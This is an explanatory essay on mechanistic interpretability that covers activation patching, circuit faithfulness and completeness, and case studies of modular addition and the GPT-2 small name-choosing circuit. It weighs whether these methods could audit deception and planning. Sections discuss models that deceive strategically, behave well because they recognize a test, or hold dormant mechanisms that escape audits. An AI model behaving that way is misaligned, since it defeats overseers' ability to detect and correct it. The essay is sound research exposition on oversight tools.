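# Can Reverse Engineering Single Behaviors of Neural Networks Scale to Auditing Deception and Planning?

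## What it means to reverse engineer a behavior, and what an audit would need

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its parameters, often billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what they do. To learn how the network does something, a researcher has to work backwards, as a programmer does with compiled software and no source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions by experiment.

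Some of this research attempts exhaustive reverse engineering of one narrow behavior, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right name in a sentence. This means explaining every part of the network that matters to the behavior, well enough to predict the behavior from the explanation. Part of the appeal is that the same methods might one day be used in alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden goals or other unwanted tendencies.

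### How a transformer produces a word

Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. Each layer then adds something to the vector at every token position. The running total is the residual stream, and layers pass their results to later layers through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

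h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so the stream's final state is the sum of the original token vectors and every component's contribution. This makes reverse engineering easier, because researchers can meaningfully ask what a single component added.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head calculates weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of what it extracts from them. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a head at "in" might put most of its weight on "Colosseum", bringing information about the landmark to the position where the model must produce the next word. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, the activations of its neurons, applies a simple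 nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the stream's size. The model often seems to retrieve facts in these layers.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The model outputs a token, appends it to the input, and runs again.

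### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers can represent a network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given behavior. Localization means finding which components make up the circuit, and explanation means working out what each one computes and how they operate together. A researcher can measure precisely how much a particular attention head matters to an answer without knowing what the head does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, observes that most current research addresses only fragments of the goal of reverse engineering a network.

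The standard tool for localization is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input and measures the effect on the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations, then runs it unaltered on the Colosseum prompt. In a third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

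The numbers in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower prompt | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Colosseum prompt | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Colosseum prompt, one MLP layer patched | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Colosseum prompt, one attention head patched | 8.3 | 11.4 | −3.1 |

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference, shown in the last column, and rescale it so that 0 matches the unaltered Colosseum run and 1 matches the Eiffel Tower run. The MLP layer then scores (2 + 4) / (5 + 4), or 0.67, and the attention head scores 0.9 / 9, or 0.1. Repeating this for every component shows where the landmark's identity matters.

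The map depends heavily on the pair of prompts. Both prompts above are in English and call for a city, so patching between them will not reveal the components that handle English or establish that the answer is a city. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead locate the components that handle the language. They also warn that a patching result does not support claims about the model's behavior on untested prompts.

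Ablation is less precise. It removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to an average. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on receiving a typical one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small picks a name to complete a sentence. They found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results and used averages instead. Averaging removes the information that varies from sentence to sentence but keeps what stays constant.

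The direction of a patch matters too. Copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer "Paris". Copying the other way tests whether "Paris" can survive without it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can give very different results. If the right answer requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still wrong, but breaking either one ruins the answer. If either component alone is enough, breaking A achieves nothing, because B is still enough, but restoring either one works. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter. Real networks contain backups of this kind. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups compensated for about 70 percent of the effect of disabling a component, which made it look less than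 a third as important as it was.

### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a candidate circuit, and later work has kept the criteria but changed the formulas. F is the average score on the task, such as the logit difference over many prompts. M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated.

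**Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's behavior on the task. Wang and colleagues measured the gap |F(M) − F(C)|. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use a ratio:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

If the model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. A perfect circuit scores 1.

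**Completeness** asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. A faithful circuit can fail badly here. Imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which produces the answer. A researcher who finds one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit and half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore asked that circuit and model stay alike under damage: for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. Nobody can check every subset, since a circuit of 26 components has about 67 million of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a cheaper test, which removes the whole circuit and measures what performance is left:

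completeness = (F(M without C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

The ideal value is 0, despite the name. This version detects the twin circuit but can miss a backup component that takes its input from the circuit's early stages. Removing the whole circuit cuts off the backup's input, so nothing seems to be left over, whereas removing only the last stage would have exposed the backup.

**Minimality** means that every component in the circuit is needed. In the original definition, each component v must have some set K of other circuit components such that removing v after removing K changes the score substantially, so that |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| is large. Many studies now report a simpler measure, the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports this fraction and also compares each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same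 size, a sensible check that a small circuit performs better than a random one.

The criteria can conflict. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that smaller circuits tend to be less faithful, and according to Barez and colleagues, the typical circuit explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behavior. Averages can also hide errors on individual prompts. If a circuit overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the other half, its faithfulness can still be near 1. Sharkey and colleagues report evidence that real circuits approximate the average well but individual prompts poorly. This should concern an auditor looking for one rare lie among thousands of honest answers, because a circuit that matches the average could still fail to account for the lie.

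The three criteria also don't test an explanation of how the circuit works. They cover only which components are in it, so a circuit could meet all three even if the researchers who found it couldn't say what any component computes. A method called causal scrubbing goes further by testing a hypothesis about what the components compute. If the hypothesis treats two inputs as equivalent for some component, researchers can swap that component's activations between the inputs and check whether the behavior stays intact, as it should if the hypothesis is right.

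### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Heads, layers and neurons are convenient units because the architecture supplies them, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. A 1,000-dimensional space has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more at nearly right angles. If few features are active at once, they interfere with each other only a little, and each neuron helps represent many of them. Researchers dispute how much superposition explains, since neurons can come to respond to several concepts without it.

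A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, commonly several times larger than the number of dimensions. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where h is the original activation vector, ĥ is its reconstruction, each z is the strength of one feature, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. What comes out is a dictionary without definitions. Researchers, or other language models, look through the passages that activate a feature most strongly and infer what it stands for. Circuits can use such features as their nodes. The reconstruction is never exact, though, so an explanation in terms of features leaves out whatever part of h the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

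### What makes a study exhaustive

Plenty of useful interpretability research does not try to be exhaustive. For example, researchers found a single direction in the activations of chat models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests, and adding or subtracting it changes the behavior. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not show the direction to be the only way the model represents refusal, or a full account of it. Researchers can also use the direction to control refusal without knowing how the model detects that a request is harmful, or how the direction changes the words of the reply.

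An exhaustive study must also account for every component that matters to the behavior, including backups and components that make the right answer less likely, and identify what each one computes. The resulting explanation must predict what the network will do on inputs the researchers did not use to build it, including inputs on which the network should fail. Even then, it covers only one behavior over a stated range of inputs, and explaining the whole network is a far larger task.

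### What an auditor wants to know

Strategic deception means causing someone to believe something false because doing so serves a goal. In planning, a model chooses its present output for the sake of a later one. An auditor needs to know whether the model contains such a computation, when it runs, and, if nobody has found it, whether it is really absent.

Presence is the easiest to establish because it takes only one well-tested example. Sharkey and colleagues think that even shallow, correlational descriptions of components could flag worrying cognition today, and that explaining only the components active in worrying situations might be enough.

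Knowing when the computation runs is harder, because a detector has to fire when it runs and not otherwise. A feature that is active whenever a model deceives someone may also be active whenever the model reads a detective novel. Sharkey and colleagues accept that it may be difficult to distinguish a model recognizing deception from a model producing it, but argue that a detector that flags both could still help catch the second. That seems right for triage, but such a detector would be less useful for monitoring millions of conversations, where reviewers would lose time to false alarms.

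Exhaustive reverse engineering looks most attractive when auditors want to show that something is absent from a model. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioral tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. A complete explanation of an answer would show whether anything deceptive went into it. But an explanation that covers 70 percent of a behavior leaves 30 percent that could involve something else, and an explanation that is complete on the tested prompts does not rule out a mechanism that stays dormant on all of them. To rule that out, auditors would need to enumerate what the whole network can do, a goal researchers call enumerative safety, or prove that their explanation holds for every relevant input. Nanda, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive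 AI*, does not expect current research paradigms to yield highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise", though he considers interpretability worth investing in.

### Three senses of scaling

People who ask whether this work scales may mean to larger models, to more behaviors, or to behaviors spread over long outputs. Progress on one of these may not bring progress on the others.

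Larger models have more parts to test. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which makes 144 heads and 9,504 pairs in which one head could feed another in a later layer. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads and 507,904 such pairs. Researchers have faster methods, including one that uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection between components from two forward passes and one backward pass. These methods are approximate, and they only speed up finding the relevant components, so researchers still have to work out what those components do.

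Auditors also cannot avoid the problem by studying only small models, because these may lack the behaviors of interest, and a model that cannot do a task has no circuit for it. Mueller and colleagues tested models on easy grade-school science questions. GPT-2 small got 3 percent right, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model almost seventy times its size, got 93 percent.

Each additional behavior needs a separate study with its own prompts, contrasting prompts and measure of success, and those choices partly define what the researchers are studying. The behaviors explained so far are also unrepresentative. Researchers picked tasks that were simple to define and study, a practice Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability", and attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. Even if researchers explained a hundred such behaviors, they would learn little about the next one that is harder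 to define or study, whatever the size of the model.

Long outputs are also difficult to audit because most circuit-discovery methods explain the production of only one token. Barez and colleagues say the computation behind behavior that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to identify and summarize. A 500-token answer takes 500 runs of the model, each with its own flow of information, and each run processes the text that earlier runs produced. An answer may mislead without containing a false word, since the deception could lie in what the model leaves out, or in a choice it made in the first sentence and followed for three paragraphs. Even a perfect explanation of how the model produced one token might therefore not reveal the deception.

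## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer: the most complete explanation

The most complete explanation of a behavior so far is of a very small transformer that only does addition modulo 113. It takes two whole numbers between 0 and 112, adds them, and outputs the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Clocks do the same with 12, which is why three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network and then worked out how it gets its answers.

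The network has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The network quickly memorized those pairs but did badly on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

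### Adding by rotating

The network represents each number a as the point at angle wa on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because full turns lead back to the same point, a sum and its remainder after division by 113 land in the same place.

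The network has only the sines and cosines to work with, so it combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then compares the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network does it at several frequencies and adds the results, with a weight α for each frequency:

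logit(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

In the network that the researchers studied most closely, k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Addition modulo 7 is small enough to do by hand. Take a = 5 and b = 4, so the answer should be 2. At k = 1, each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identities give

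cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The table shows each candidate's scores at two frequencies, with both weights set to 1.

| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
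| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency picks the right answer by a margin of only 0.38, and adding a second widens the margin to 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, wrong answers can score much closer to the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies, so the network needs a third to lower its total.

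### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm after noticing that activations throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. They then used the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The token vectors used only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any significant extent, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The formula above, with its five cosines, explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits across all inputs and answers. When the researchers replaced the network's logits with the formula's, the loss (a measure of error) on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

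Ablations also supported the explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70 percent. The parts of the logits that the explanation left out were therefore slightly harmful noise. Four more networks with different random starting weights also used the algorithm, each with its own set of three or four frequencies. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network learns.

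The researchers also used the explanation to study how the network changed during training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only the five key frequencies kept. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized without using the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means the network was gradually switching to the rotation algorithm. Its loss on unseen pairs barely changed during this period. Performance on those pairs jumped only afterward, while a training penalty on large weights was removing the memorized answers.

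This result should appeal most to an auditor, because measurements inside the network revealed a new ability before any test of its answers could. But the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to measure. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually apply progress measures retroactively to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

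### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the rotation algorithm is only one of the ways small transformers do modular addition. They trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the rotation algorithm, which they called the clock, but a transformer whose attention weights were fixed learned a different one, which they called the pizza.

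The clock has to multiply the cosine of one number by the cosine of the other, and attention can do this, because a head multiplies what it reads by a weight that itself depends on the input. With fixed attention, the network can only average the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The bracket points in the direction of half the sum. The MLP then doubles the angle, which gives the direction of the whole sum. Doubling also fixes the cases in which the factor in front is negative and the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the center, because opposite directions become the same direction when their angles double. The logit for an answer c is then

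|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor distinguishes the pizza from the clock. When a and b lie opposite each other on the circle, it is 0 and that frequency provides no information about the sum. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the center, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Zhong and colleagues checked this by restricting the pizza network to a single circle. Accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall, and to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. Three circles together reached 91.4 percent, since each provides information where the others don't. The clock network did not show this pattern of errors. Other networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel or arranged the numbers in shapes other than circles.

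The two algorithms are easy to confuse. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula explains 81 percent of the variance in artificial logits generated by the pizza formula, and vice versa. That is a good score by the usual standards of circuit research, so a researcher who had considered only one formula might well have accepted it even if the network used the other. The paper therefore tests whether adding the pizza formula to the clock formula improves the fit. The addition hardly improves the fit for the paper's own networks, which is evidence that they use the clock algorithm.

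The original explanation also had a gap in the middle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that earlier researchers had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and it is not obvious how a sum of such neurons could double an angle. Yip and colleagues found that in pizza networks the sum approximates an integral:

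∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running over a full turn. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, as in a school exercise on estimating areas. The finding held in 150 further networks, all with fixed attention. It took more than a year to get from an algorithm that predicted the network's output almost perfectly to an account of how its neurons carry out one step of a sister algorithm.

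McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every set. They tested this in MLPs and transformers of one to four layers and found, as their theory predicts, that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also finds the rotation algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time.

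The clock and the pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on how much detail you want. Researchers can use the abstract strategy to decide what to look for in the next network. An auditor who needs to know where a model will fail needs the more detailed description, because the abstract one leaves out that a pizza is weak on opposite pairs.

### Two explanations of the same networks

The clock and pizza explanations describe different networks, but in the next case two teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed about what it was doing.

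The task was to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. Five items have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call a set that combines this way a group, and the numbers modulo 113 form a simpler one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks with one hidden layer solve any such task with a generalization of the clock. The network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations.

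Their evidence resembled the evidence for the clock. Two families of matrices accounted for nearly all of the network's input vectors, and the predicted scores explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing the directions corresponding to the product of the larger matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment and found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers. They noticed instead that almost every neuron gave the same response to all the permutations in certain sets, called cosets, such as the set of all permutations that put item 1 in position 5. On their account, each neuron helps to establish whether the answer belongs to one coset, and the network identifies the answer by combining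 this information from many neurons. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted this account equally well. For instance, the logits match the matrix formula because the formula also tracks how many cosets two permutations share.

They also tried to break the network in predictable ways. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution should stop the contributions from canceling and ruin the answer, while flipping both should do no harm. As expected, accuracy fell to 0 with one sign flipped and stayed at 100 percent with both flipped.

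Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had described real properties of individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. In the main example, the network stores five evenly spaced vectors, and the matrix for any permutation rearranges them. The neurons correspond to pairs of these vectors. This accounts for both the matrices and the cosets, because all the permutations that send a given vector to the same place form a coset. It also explains why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The more common family needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 100.

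Wu and colleagues then repeated the sign-flipping and related experiments on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and got results in the same direction. Such experiments can refute an explanation, but passing them is fairly weak evidence that the explanation is right. Most of the evidence for circuits in larger models comes from experiments of this kind.

### Proof as a test of understanding

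A stricter test of an explanation is what it allows you to prove. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that you can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, which takes a lot of computation but no understanding. Someone who understands the network should need much less computation to get a guarantee. The length of the proof and the strength of the guarantee therefore measure how good the explanation is.

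Gross and colleagues tried this on transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it and copies what it attends to, so the largest number contributes most to the output. To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that compute a minimum accuracy from a network's weights, and proved that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy. Where the explanation does not determine what some part of the network contributes, the program uses the worst possible value for accuracy, which the researchers call pessimal ablation.

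The table shows four of their 102 proof strategies, averaged over 151 networks.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Split the network into three paths and check each by brute force | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement in how errors are added | 34.9% | 2 million |

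A little understanding of the network cuts the computation needed for a proof by a factor of about four million, while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee much more. The networks are still right 99.92 percent of the time, but the shortest proofs cannot show this, because the explanation leaves small terms unaccounted for and the proof must cover the case where they all reduce the right answer's lead at once. Suppose the explanation implies that the right answer leads by 5 logits, and that three unexplained terms could each change the lead by up to 2. These terms might nearly cancel in reality, but the proof must allow for a loss of 6, so it cannot count that input as correct.

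This happened with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices together. A single pattern, the size of the number, accounts for nearly all of the final product. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small. If so, the problem will get worse in deeper networks, where errors can compound over more steps.

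Wu and colleagues used this test on the rival accounts of permutation networks. They built an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and counted an input as correct only if

lead of the right answer in the idealized network > largest possible difference between the idealized and real networks

The coset explanation could not guarantee accuracy above 0 percent for any of the 100 networks they trained. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time that brute force took, but nothing for roughly half. Many of the networks where it failed did depart from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the pairs of vectors, so the test caught gaps that the earlier experiments had missed. A strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0 percent may only mean that the proof was too loose, since the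 coset explanation got 0 percent even though it was partly right.

Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct them automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but covers many layers at once. The method gives meaningful guarantees for single MLP layers in small language models that write children's stories, but none for a whole model, because the error terms are too large. The errors are large partly because features interact. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron supplies only about 30 percent of the total input from features, so a proof that considers one feature at a time leaves most of that input unexplained. Changing how the crosscoder is trained raised that share to 60 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, but a proof about a whole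 model is still far off.

### Why this case was tractable

The modular addition network was much easier to reverse engineer because it is small. It has one layer and fewer than 230,000 parameters, so there were few places to look for a mechanism. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual effort, and they expect that larger models will require automated methods.

The model also had only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could plot a neuron's response to every input and test every ablation on all of them. This left no untested inputs on which an undetected mechanism could become active.

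Finally, researchers knew the correct answer to every question and could draw on a century or more of mathematics about how to compute it. That mathematics, including Fourier transforms and cosets, showed them which patterns to look for. Stander and colleagues list these advantages but say that the work was still hard and the circuits surprised them. The proofs depend even more directly on a known answer, since a guarantee of accuracy needs a formal definition of what counts as accurate. Nobody can specify which replies would be deceptive in every conversation a chatbot might have, so an auditor cannot yet formally state, and therefore cannot prove, that a model never deceives.

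## Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small: a 26-head circuit and its revisions

Language models lack the advantages that helped researchers explain modular addition. In the best-known attempt to explain one language model behavior in full, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name appears twice. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI).

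Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The indirect object had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. Its average probability was only 49 percent because other words could also come next, which the logit difference ignores.

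### Following the sentence through the circuit

A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this rule and sorted them into seven classes.

The circuit starts at the second "John", where three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Four induction heads also detect the repeat, but they rely on two previous token heads, which have already copied information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". This information lets the induction heads identify "went" as a word that followed "John" and attend to it.

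The remaining heads work at the last word, "to", where the model predicts the answer. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass on what the earlier heads recorded there. This reduces the attention that three name mover heads give to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. The last eight are backup name mover heads, which do little of the copying until researchers disable the name movers.

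The S-inhibition heads could be transmitting "avoid John" or "avoid the name in second place". To find out, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on altered sentences. A sentence with different names in the same order kept the position information but removed the name, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping Mary and John in the first clause kept the name but reversed the position. The logit difference then fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". A simple formula fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7 percent of the original score:

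logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when the information is correct and −1 when it is reversed. The name variable can also be 0, when the information concerns an unrelated name. The heads therefore rely mainly on a pointer to the repeated name's position in the sentence. The three-step rule does not mention positions, and nobody could have inferred the pointer from the model's answers alone.

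### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes one head and lets everything after it respond. It cannot distinguish a head that writes the answer from a head that influences another head that does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. It measures the effect of a sender, such as one head, on a receiver, such as the final state of the residual stream:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
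2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the other version. Hold every other head at its original activation, so that the change cannot travel through them.
3. Record what arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original sentence a final time, change only the receiver to the recorded value, and see how far the logit difference moves.

The researchers started at the output and worked backward. They found three heads that directly increased the logit difference, which they called name movers, and two that directly decreased it, which they called negative name movers. Next, they made the name movers' queries the receiver (a query is the vector that determines what a head attends to) and found the S-inhibition heads. They then repeated the process to find the heads that the S-inhibition heads depend on.

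Path patching only locates heads, so each class needed further experiments to establish what it does. For the name movers, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They tested the duplicate token and induction heads less thoroughly, and say they skipped some checks for lack of time.

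### How the circuit scored

The circuit did well on faithfulness, recovering 87 percent of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. It also passed the minimality test, although some heads only barely did. For every head, the researchers found a situation in which removing that head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value.

The circuit did not fully pass the test for completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. The two did behave similarly when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, adding one head at a time, they found some that left the two scores 3.09 apart, almost as much as the model's entire score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret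 them.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. But it did much worse when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, so someone relying on faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete explanation.

The account leaves out the MLP layers, which is a large omission by the standard of exhaustive reverse engineering. Wang and colleagues kept all of these layers running when they tested the circuit, so the 87 percent includes whatever the layers contribute. Removing any single layer other than the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the layers after the first were removed together.

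### Backup heads and copy suppression

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads made up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. Later studies, including *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) and *ObserverBench* (2026), reproduced it. The set of "backup" heads is less certain. Wang and colleagues selected the original eight using a 2 percent threshold that they called arbitrary, and only four of them behaved much like name movers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports the expected pattern of compensation in five of the eight.

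*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the negative heads, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also already appeared, so the head suppresses it. The head seemed to work against the task only because copying gives the correct answer in IOI.

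To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues stripped it of everything except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers those tokens' logits. They then calculated

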